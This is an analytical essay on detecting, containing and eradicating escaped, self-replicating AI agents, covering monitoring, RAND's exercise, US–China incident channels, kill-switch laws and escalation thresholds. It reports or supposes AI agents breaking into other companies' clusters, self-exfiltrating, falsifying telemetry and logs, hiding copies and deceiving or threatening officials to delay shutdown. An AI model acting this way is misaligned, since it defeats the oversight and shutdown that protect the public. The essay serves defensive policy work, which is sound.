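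Software on the chip can reveal more. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that accelerators already produce, and draws on 152 workloads, including 59 disguised training jobs. It cites an earlier tool, WAVE, that identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. An engineer could use such a tool on one suspect server, but not on a whole data centre. A copy that controlled its server might also falsify the readings. Barnett and colleagues therefore give software monitoring their lowest rating for readiness and warn that it may be easier to subvert than other methods.

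In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that the size and timing of encrypted packets from a chatbot could reveal the topic of a conversation. For many of the models they tested, their method caught only 5–20% of conversations on a chosen topic, but it raised no false alarms even when other conversations outnumbered these 10,000 to one. Such a method might help to find an agent that has copied its surrounding software but still calls a company's model. It would reveal little about a copy whose model and software run on the same server, because the text passing between them never crosses the network.

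A cloud provider's own records may be the best source, since the provider can compare a server's activity with what the customer normally does. For example, accelerators that a hospital uses in office hours should not be busy all night and sending data to unfamiliar addresses. The difficulty is that customers also change their habits for innocent reasons. Accuracy figures from power measurements don't show how often this comparison would catch a hijacked server, or how many honest customers it would flag. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that our ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. The research above supports her, because it has made most progress on recognising training, while an agent in hiding would mainly be doing inference.

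### Running one model on scattered devices

If large servers became too dangerous to use, an agent might divide its model among many ordinary machines. Petals, a research system that lets volunteers share their graphics cards, gives a rough idea of the speed. It ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token a second over the internet, including on 14 small servers across Europe and North America. It reportedly ran a newer model with 70 billion parameters at up to six tokens a second.

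At one token a second, a step of 1,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. That is about twice as fast as the earlier estimate for a trillion-parameter model on 44 gaming cards, mainly because each token passes through fewer machines in sequence. An agent running at this speed would still be too slow to fight responders in real time, but it could send fraudulent emails or wait for a search to end. Models that use only part of their weights for each token would reduce the computation on each device, but they would not remove the delay between devices.

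Scattered devices would also be hard to notice. For a model like BLOOM, each machine passes on about 30 kilobytes per token, so at Petals' speed its traffic is less than a video call's. But finding one device gives investigators the addresses of its neighbours, so a divided copy has many more places to start looking than a copy on a single server.

### Measurements that would settle the question

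The first unknown is how fast the copies would spread. The servers in the test by Air and colleagues each had a single easy flaw and no other defences. A more informative trial would put agents on a large closed network with ordinary security, administrators on duty and a limited number of accelerators, then count the working copies each day. The trial should continue after the easy targets have gone, because the copies will spread more slowly from then on. Researchers would have to repeat it with each new generation of models.

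Cloud companies could hold drills to measure how well they find and remove rogue agents. A tester would secretly place harmless programs that behave like an agent on servers at several providers and record how long each one ran before somebody stopped it. The median time matters less than the share that nobody finds, since the calculation with the refuge shows how much a few permanent survivors can do. The tester should also count the innocent customers whose work the search interrupted.

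Responders could use the same method in a real emergency to estimate how many copies remain hidden. Suppose they plant 100 harmless test programs, and a search finds 60 of them along with 300 real copies. If the real copies are equally easy to find, there are about 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500 in total, and about 200 are still hidden. A capable agent would probably hide better than the test programs, so responders should treat 500 as a minimum.

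Governments also need to know how many suitable servers an agent could get. The number of accelerators that are idle, poorly secured or in places that would refuse to isolate them matters more than the world total. If those accelerators supported only a few hundred copies of a frontier model, a fairly slow response could be enough. But even removing 30% of copies a day might not be enough if compressed models of similar ability could run on millions of home computers.

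## Would governments and companies act together in time?

Even a slow clean-up depends on many organisations acting at once. A cloud provider can isolate its own servers and a bank can freeze accounts, but the agent can move to a company or country that has not yet acted. Supporters of isolation, surveillance and sanctions therefore assume that enough companies and governments would agree on what was happening and respond within hours or days. Nobody has had to test this in a real escape, so the closest evidence comes from crisis exercises and police operations against criminal networks.

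### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that RAND began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They had to advise the president on a response. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. One group was made up entirely of officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players.

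The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

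The players' choice of response depended mainly on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do | Where that left China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | The enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | A partner they needed at once |

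These responses were incompatible. If the United States sent forces to pre-empt China near Taiwan, it could hardly expect Chinese help with closing networks at the same time. Players who feared further attacks were also uncomfortable waiting for better evidence and leaned towards more aggressive action.

A short calculation shows how sure a government should be before it retaliates. Let p be the probability that China was responsible, W the harm from wrongly retaliating, and M the harm from wrongly cooperating with the attacker. Retaliation has the lower expected harm only if p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as

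p > W / (W + M)

If wrongly retaliating against a nuclear power would be nine times as bad as wrongly cooperating with it, the government should be more than 90% sure before it retaliates. It is unlikely to be that sure in the first few days. Even OpenAI needed nine days to connect its own agents with the July attack on Hugging Face.

The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They named three:

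- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

The second of these is also the first step in containing an agent, so responders could start it before deciding who was to blame.

All four groups wanted to attack the agent in the second half, but they did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted several things that they thought the United States lacked:

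- a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, work out where it came from and judge whether an attack was deliberate
- a way to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, with the help of the companies that make them, some of which are foreign
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- communications that the agent could not have compromised
- ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis
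- a back channel to China for discussing a rogue agent, set up beforehand
- a detailed response plan.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agent had spread as far as it does in the second half of the game. They also recognised that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the agent was doing. The two groups that discussed public messaging could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

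The exercise is better evidence about what officials would argue over than about what would work. The players learn the answer to the attribution question from the scenario after a week, so the exercise could not test how long real investigators would need or whether anyone would believe them. The players represented only the US government. Nobody had to persuade a Chinese official or a reluctant chief executive, and mistakes had no real consequences. Smith and colleagues also changed details of the scenario between runs, and RAND analysts picked out the main issues from notes. Four runs are too few to estimate how often a real council would choose badly. Still, the responses would conflict whoever was playing, because a government cannot easily threaten a country and enlist its help at the same time.

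### How long joint police operations take

Police have often worked across borders to shut down networks of hijacked computers. Emotet, one of the largest, gave other criminals a way into companies' systems. German federal police began investigating it in August 2018. Europol announced 29 months later, on 27 January 2021, that authorities from Germany, the Netherlands, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, Britain, Canada and the United States had taken it over.

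Investigators needed much of that time to map several hundred servers, since any they missed could have let the operators back in. Each country also had to act under its own law. Germany sent formal requests for legal assistance to its partners. Dutch police hacked into suspects' systems under a legal power they had held since 2019. Foreign officers, not the FBI, replaced the malware with a harmless file on servers outside the United States. That file removed Emotet from infected computers on 25 April 2021, but a new version was spreading by mid-November, less than ten months after the takeover.

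A more recent operation involved companies as well as police. In May 2025 Microsoft, the US Justice Department, Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre acted against Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected computers in the previous two months. It used a civil lawsuit in Georgia to seize or block about 2,300 web domains. On 19 May the Justice Department used warrants to seize two domains where Lumma's customers logged in. Lumma's operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those on 21 May. By July, the security company Trend Micro was seeing almost as much Lumma activity as before the operation.

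The one-day response to Lumma's new domains is encouraging, but the investigators already had an open case, a court involved and partners who knew what to do. An unfamiliar agent would leave them much less time to prepare. At the 20% daily growth rate used earlier, ten copies would become about 2,400 in a month if they could find enough hardware. In July, OpenAI's agents took over several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours.

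An emergency response could be faster than these operations because it would not have to collect evidence for a trial or catch anyone. European and North American police also do not have to build a new coalition for each round of takedowns, because they have carried out several together since May 2024 under the name Operation Endgame. But these countries already cooperate closely, and an agent could have copies in China and Russia, which do not belong to that group.

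### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw those talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship.

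The incidents of summer 2026 gave the US and Chinese governments something more specific to discuss. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). On 26 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

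Progress since then has been modest. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what a government should do after receiving a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, but no written statement included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next round of AI talks was set for 27 November, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according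 to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The US and China could use their planned AI incident channel to send a warning, a question or a denial, but nothing they have published obliges either government to report an escape, search for copies or isolate a data centre. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger for a notice. He adds that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise it might not know about them. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for sending a notice.

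Chinese commentators have raised the same problem. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. This is more demanding than the September announcement and suggests that binding duties have some support in Beijing, though a commentary does not commit the government.

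The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a situation close to RAND's scenario, in which an agent gets into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his argument and a fund manager's remark that the real questions are how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end".

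Earlier hotlines give only limited reason for confidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to give its telegrams to a Western Union messenger. Lawfare recounts that a hotline replaced this arrangement the next year, and that leaders used it during the Six-Day War and later crises. But *call me maybe*, a short investigation by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence on whether hotlines work. One difficulty is that nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without a hotline.

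China's record is less promising. Beijing rarely uses its crisis links with Washington during a crisis, according to War on the Rocks. It suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

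Regular contact might make officials more willing to answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need to talk regularly before an emergency. Koh, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draws on a maritime agreement under which the two militaries have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. Officials could use the AI channel in a similar way, to exchange notices about minor incidents. They would then already know their counterparts and have received messages from them before a real warning arrived.

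### Safety institutes and duties to report

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. They run joint tests and compare methods for evaluating AI models. In an emergency, the institutes' staff could help identify a model, especially if one institute had tested it before release. The network has no authority to shut anything down, and its members have no published agreement to act together if a model escapes.

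Reporting duties are stronger because they have legal force, although their deadlines vary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice promise a first report within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

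With 20% daily growth, the number of copies would multiply by 2.5 in five days and by 15 in 15 days. Legal definitions could also delay reporting. In California, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can be reportable sooner if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that escaped quietly might therefore trigger no report until it hurt somebody.

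| Arrangement | What it can trigger | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | A warning or a request for information | Oblige either government to report or act |
| Network of safety institutes | Joint testing and technical advice | Order a shutdown or bring in China |
| EU AI Act | A report to the AI Office, and a demand to restrict or withdraw the model | Remove copies from machines the developer does not control |
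| California's law | A report to the state's emergency office | Let that office order a shutdown |
| White House accord | Internal monitoring and outside audits | Impose penalties on a company that breaks its promises |

The accord in the last row is a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and six companies. On 3 December 2026 they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those controls should cover models that access other systems in unexpected ways. They could help a company notice an escape, but none of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to warn the government or other companies.

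A warning would have to pass through several of these arrangements to cross a border. A company would tell its regulator, the regulator would tell the foreign ministry or Treasury, and an official there would decide whether to call Beijing. The laws set a deadline only for the company's report. The US shutdown bill, if Congress passed it, could add an order to stop on the American side.

### Reasons to cooperate and reasons to hold back

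Optimists point out that governments have unusually good reason to cooperate against an agent with no owner, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. It could steal from Chinese banks as easily as from American ones, and neither government would lose an ally if it were destroyed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements in which Chinese leaders, including Xi, discuss the governance and risks of AI.

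That interest may not be enough if each government doubts that the other will act. Suppose the agent survives unless both countries remove their copies. Its survival would cost each country D, and removing the copies on its own territory would cost C. A country that held back could keep a captured copy worth V. If it thinks there is a probability q that the other will act, then acting leaves it with an expected loss of C + (1 − q) × D. Holding back leaves it with D − V. Acting is therefore better only if

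q > (C + V) / D

If the agent would do $100 billion of damage and removing it would cost $10 billion, a government should act if it thinks the other government is more than 10% likely to act too. If a captured copy of the agent is worth $60 billion, the government needs to be more than 70% confident. If the removal cost and the value of the copy together exceed the damage, even certainty that the other government will act is not enough to justify acting.

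A captured copy of the agent could well be very valuable. If the agent came from a leading American company, its weights might give a rival government a model it could neither buy nor build. The agent might also have found security flaws that an intelligence agency could use. Even a government that wanted the agent gone might secretly keep one copy to study. Joint inspections could make this harder but not rule it out.

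The country that lost the agent also has reasons to withhold information. Other governments would need to know how to recognise the agent and which flaws it was exploiting, but that information would also help them copy or attack American systems. Triolo says that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Sharing a list of the agent's internet addresses and wallets would be one such exchange, and would probably be more useful in the first hours than sharing its weights.

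Rivalry between the US and China makes this harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether a request to shut down data centres was meant to stop an agent or to slow a competitor. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue, but treats the Hugging Face incident as a reason to keep talking.

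Each side would also have to consider a false flag, in which a state carries out an attack and blames a rogue agent. Suppose investigators start with a 20% belief that an agent acted alone and an 80% belief that a state was behind the attack. They then find traces of a model that is known to have escaped, which they would expect in 90% of genuine cases. If states would leave such traces in only 2% of their own attacks, the probability of a rogue agent rises to

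(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 92%

If states would leave such evidence in 30% of their attacks, the probability that a rogue agent was responsible rises only to 43%. Once an escape is public, a state can run its own copy of the same model or imitate its methods, which weakens this evidence just as everyone starts looking for it. Early notice through the incident channel would help, because a government that reported an escape before any attack would be more believable than one that blamed a rogue agent afterwards. Such a notice would not be proof, since a government planning an attack could send one first.

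Companies may hesitate even when governments want to cooperate. A developer that reports an escape invites lawsuits and investigations, and may have to stop work that its competitors can continue. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the intrusion into its health portal. Cloud providers that announce an agent is on their servers could also lose customers who were never affected. Some companies have acted quickly, however. Hugging Face published its intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and Microsoft went to court over Lumma without waiting for an order. In both cases the companies or their customers were the victims, whereas a company whose own model has escaped would be reporting its own mistake, possibly before anyone else had noticed. A rival that found a copy of that model on its servers would also have a reason to keep quiet, because the weights might be worth more than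 everything else on the machine.

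## When would the response do more harm than the agent?

Governments that overcame their mistrust and acted together could still do too much. Isolating a rented server disrupts its user's work for a few days, but cutting off a country's electricity can kill people within hours. Vermeer warns that an extreme measure such as an electromagnetic pulse could do more harm than the agent. Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 is the fullest attempt to define how far a response should go.

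### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. No response plan will help if recovery is impossible, so people have to change the conditions beforehand to make recovery possible, even if it would still be extremely costly. One of his examples is a robot that stops working unless a facility under human control regularly renews its permission. The rest of his framework deals with incidents that people could still bring under control.

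He divides those incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because AI systems interact too quickly or because society depends on them too heavily. For example, competing AI systems might drain a market of cash before anyone could step in.

Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, automatic interruptions that are easy to reset, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall sharply. They work because the trouble ends once the systems are disconnected. An adversary adapts, so for deliberate attacks Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate deliberately, authorising each step and keeping it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He admits that he offers no way to tell accidental from adversarial incidents while they are happening. A short automatic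 pause is a sensible start in either case.

Both kinds of response target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power that an AI system depends on. An agent could survive in one region with only some of these, for example by running on a server after losing its robots and factories. Gruetzemacher groups the measures into three classes.

| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident | What it disrupts |
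|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the agent | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, compulsory human checks | One facility at most |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying compute, acting with other countries | Emergency orders by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency compute controls | Cloud regions, networks, fleets of robots |
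| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links | Food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

### Four kinds of adversary

Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial agents by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves in infrastructure.

| | Not yet entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
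| Less capable | Nuisance rogue | Swarm of replicating agents |
| Highly capable | Self-exfiltration window | Entrenched rogue AI |

A nuisance rogue may resist shutdown and do real harm, but it lacks the skill or access that would make it hard to contain, so Class 0 measures should be enough. The closest example is OpenAI's agents in July, which broke into another company while OpenAI still controlled the machines they ran on.

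During the self-exfiltration window, responders should immediately isolate the computers that the newly escaped agent still depends on. If they know which cluster the agent is in but not which computers, shutting down the whole cluster for a few hours could be justified even if the agent has not harmed anyone, because this may be the last time a single shutdown is enough to stop it.

A swarm consists of many agents of modest ability, spread over cloud servers and consumer devices, that together are hard to eradicate. Cutting a country's power to stop them would be far out of proportion, and many would restart when the power came back. It makes more sense to repeat Class 0 measures in many places and to restrict networks only if the swarm starts to threaten essential services.

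An entrenched rogue AI is capable, deeply embedded and actively resisting. It may control money or physical assets, and it will have prepared for attempts to contain it. This is the only one of the four cases in which Class 2 measures could be reasonable, but they are also least likely to work here because the agent has had time to arrange backups.

### How large the averted loss has to be

Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes warranted when the damage to society exceeds roughly what the measures themselves would cause. This guards against overreaction. Taken literally, however, it would make responders wait for damage that they could have prevented, and an agent in the self-exfiltration window may have done none yet. It is better to consider the future loss that a measure would avert. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, w the chance that the measure works, L the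 loss it would avert and C its cost. Acting is worthwhile if

p × w × L > C

With a 5% chance that the threat is real, a 20% chance that the measure works and a cost of $1 trillion, this becomes

L > $1 trillion ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = $100 trillion

The measure would have to avert a loss of $100 trillion, or about 90% of world output in 2024, which the World Bank estimates at about $111 trillion. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess transport safety rules, so $100 trillion also corresponds to nearly 8 million lives.

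An expensive measure is even harder to justify when a cheaper one is available. If a $10 billion measure has a 15% chance of working, the $1 trillion measure adds only 5 percentage points for an extra $990 billion, and the loss would have to exceed $396 trillion to justify choosing it.

If L is unlimited because the agent could cause human extinction, even a one-in-a-million threat justifies shutting everything down, and governments would have to do so at almost every alarm. Drastic measures can also cause catastrophes. In the example, the measure would avert the disaster in only 1% of cases (5% × 20%), so a 1% chance of starting an equally terrible nuclear war would cancel the benefit.

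### What outages cost and how many people they kill

Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a temporary internet shutdown in a highly connected country costs $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. If all 8 billion people lived in such countries, a worldwide shutdown would cost about $19 billion a day and reach $1 trillion after 53 days. The actual cost would probably be far higher, because economies depend more on the internet than they did in 2016 and no country could rely on neighbours that were still online.

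A much smaller failure gives some idea of the difference. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies alone lost $5.4 billion directly.

Power cuts are more expensive. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's modelled a cyberattack that would leave 93 million Americans without electricity, some for weeks, and estimated the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The $1 trillion in the example is therefore what a severe blackout in part of one country would cost, and shutting down power across several continents would cost many times more.

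Researchers attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003, which lasted roughly a day. At the same rate, a one-day blackout of the whole United States would kill about 3,800 people. A longer blackout would kill many more people per day, as hospital generators ran out of fuel and water pumps stopped. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, many of them after the power failed. Communications failures also kill people. In September 2025, a botched upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls, and the authorities linked several deaths to it.

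Preparations can reduce the harm from a shutdown if they are in place beforehand, and Gruetzemacher argues that officials would then be more willing to act when they should.

### Stronger evidence for costlier steps

The same inequality shows how sure responders should be before they act. The table assumes that a real threat would cause a $10 trillion loss. The first two costs are guesses, and the others come from Deloitte's and Lloyd's figures.

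| Measure | Cost | Chance it works | How likely the threat must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one data centre | $10 million | 50% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Shutting down a cloud region | $5 billion | 50% | 0.1% |
| Shutting down the internet worldwide for two weeks | $265 billion | 20% | 13% |
| Cutting power to a large part of the United States | $1 trillion | 20% | 50% |

A suspicious transfer of weights could justify the first step long before anyone could prove what the agent intended. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find that the EU's AI Act and California's law generally require a developer to report an incident only after harm has happened. They argue for acting earlier when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. An escaping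 agent would usually meet the first and third conditions, but whether it meets the second depends on what it can do.

Under their own framework, other countries would be alerted immediately if weights left a developer's control, just as international health rules require governments to report a single case of smallpox. Small incidents with the same cause would be assessed together, which would help with a swarm. Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents and variants of them, but they had designed it and chosen the incidents themselves, so the exercise is weak evidence of how it would perform in an emergency. The framework also concerns warnings and coordination, which cause little disruption. Neither the framework nor the seven warning signs in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which include scheming and deception, would alone justify cutting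 off a power grid.

### False alarms

In November 1979, American missile-warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and stood down within minutes. Responders to a rogue agent would need a similar way to check an alarm, such as power readings from a meter that the agent could not have altered. An enemy might also fake an escape to make a country shut down its own infrastructure.

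Automatic triggers are affordable only for measures that cost little when triggered by mistake. Suppose 1,000 data centres each have a switch that goes off by mistake once in ten years. That makes 100 false alarms a year, which would cost $1 billion at $10 million each. A single switch that cut power to a large region by mistake once in ten years would cost $100 billion a year on average. For this reason, Gruetzemacher generally opposes circuit breakers for Class 2. He makes an exception for incidents in which people have lost the ability to respond, and suggests that a default plan may be needed if the officials in charge cannot be reached. But an attacker might then be able to trigger a blackout by cutting the officials' telephone lines.

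A circuit breaker can do harm even when it works as designed. At the start of January 2016, China introduced one that halted stock trading automatically. It stopped the market on two of the first four trading days, apparently because investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the circuit breaker that week.

Companies that build their work around one AI model face a similar risk. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a kill switch without clear standards could itself cause disruption and economic harm. Small companies may be hit hardest because they are more likely to rely on the same few models.

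### Who may authorise each step

Companies can usually stop an agent on their own machines, but Colgan and colleagues describe a case where they would struggle to. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no control over the machines, and nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials.

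If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to stop such an agent in the United States is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. They add that a capable agent could also delay a shutdown by deceiving or threatening the people who would order it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, would speed up part of this. Before issuing an emergency order, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals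 court. Requiring a company to obey before its challenge is decided suits a measure that officials can reverse, such as suspending a model. It would be a poor rule for cutting off a city's power, because people could die before the company won its appeal.

British proposals would give operators more protection but slow the response. An amendment backed by 11 members of Parliament would let a minister shut down data centres that posed a catastrophic risk, and would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government would have to give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. An agent with a fast connection could copy itself dozens of times during a full day's notice, so notice would have to be very short when an escape was suspected.

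Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September 2026, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was still available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch at all, since a copy running in Britain might be the first or the only one.

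Gruetzemacher would require approval at the highest political level for Class 2 measures, along with extremely high confidence that the threat is real. He accepts that nobody may reach such confidence quickly, which is one more reason to leave these measures until last. A sensible rule would let one duty officer isolate a server, but require a minister's approval to isolate a cloud region and the head of government's approval to cut power, with a named deputy for each of the three.

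### Acting early and the risk of warning the agent

A government that is careful about false alarms can wait too long, until the less disruptive options are gone. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people may not notice how powerful an AI system has become until it is too late to stop it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent is escaping from a data centre and would cause $1 trillion of damage. Isolating the site now costs $10 million and has an 80% chance of stopping a real escape. If officials wait two days, they will know for certain whether the threat is real. By then, however, a real agent will have spread, and they will need a regional shutdown that costs $50 billion and works half the time. The expected costs are

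- Acting now: $10 million + 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 trillion ≈ $10 billion
- Waiting: 0.05 × ($50 billion + 0.5 × $1 trillion) = $27.5 billion

Isolating the machines now is much better, even though 95% of such isolations would turn out to be unnecessary. This supports early measures that are narrow and easy to reverse. A mistake does little harm, and the isolated machines may provide the evidence officials need before they do anything more drastic.

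Acting early may warn the agent, as closing one of its accounts would. In the example, acting now is still better unless the warning lowers the chance of success from 80% to below about 45%. That could happen if the agent already has copies elsewhere, so mapping them before acting may be worth the delay. There is little reason to wait during the self-exfiltration window, when there may be no other copies to warn.

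Responders can also act without making it obvious. The House bill lists slowing a model down or reducing its computing power as alternatives to a full shutdown. A limit on outgoing data might look like ordinary congestion. A capable agent might still guess the reason, so responders should be ready to cut the connection completely.

### Checking that no copies remain

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment from what he calls threat neutralisation, which for an adversary means ensuring it cannot return. A contained agent may still exist as a stored file or an isolated copy. If the authorities restore the networks before neutralising the agent, the danger returns almost unchanged, and the agent may have learned from its failure. But the longer the search for surviving copies takes, the more damage the restrictions do. A contained copy that is still running might also try to persuade its guards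 to release it.

Nobody can inspect every disk in the world, so responders would have to infer from repeated searches that no copies remain. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that some copies have survived, and that if so, each search would have a 60% chance of finding a surviving copy. If the searches are independent, the chance that copies remain falls to 29% after one search that finds nothing, 6% after three and 1% after five.

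This works only for copies that a search can find. Suppose the initial 50% includes 10 percentage points for cases in which the only surviving copies are stored files that no search would detect. After five clean searches, the chance that copies remain is still about 17%, and further searches will hardly change it.

Smallpox is the most encouraging example of proven eradication. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, after more than two years without a natural case. But smallpox infects only humans and causes a visible rash, while a stored copy of an agent gives no sign that it exists. Even the last smallpox outbreak came from stored virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and died. A laboratory in her building was studying the virus.

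Responders could test for surviving copies of the agent by reconnecting one region at a time and watching for activity that matches the agent's. A month without such activity would be reassuring, but a copy could still be waiting for a wider reopening, so responders would need to keep the ability to disconnect each region again at short notice.

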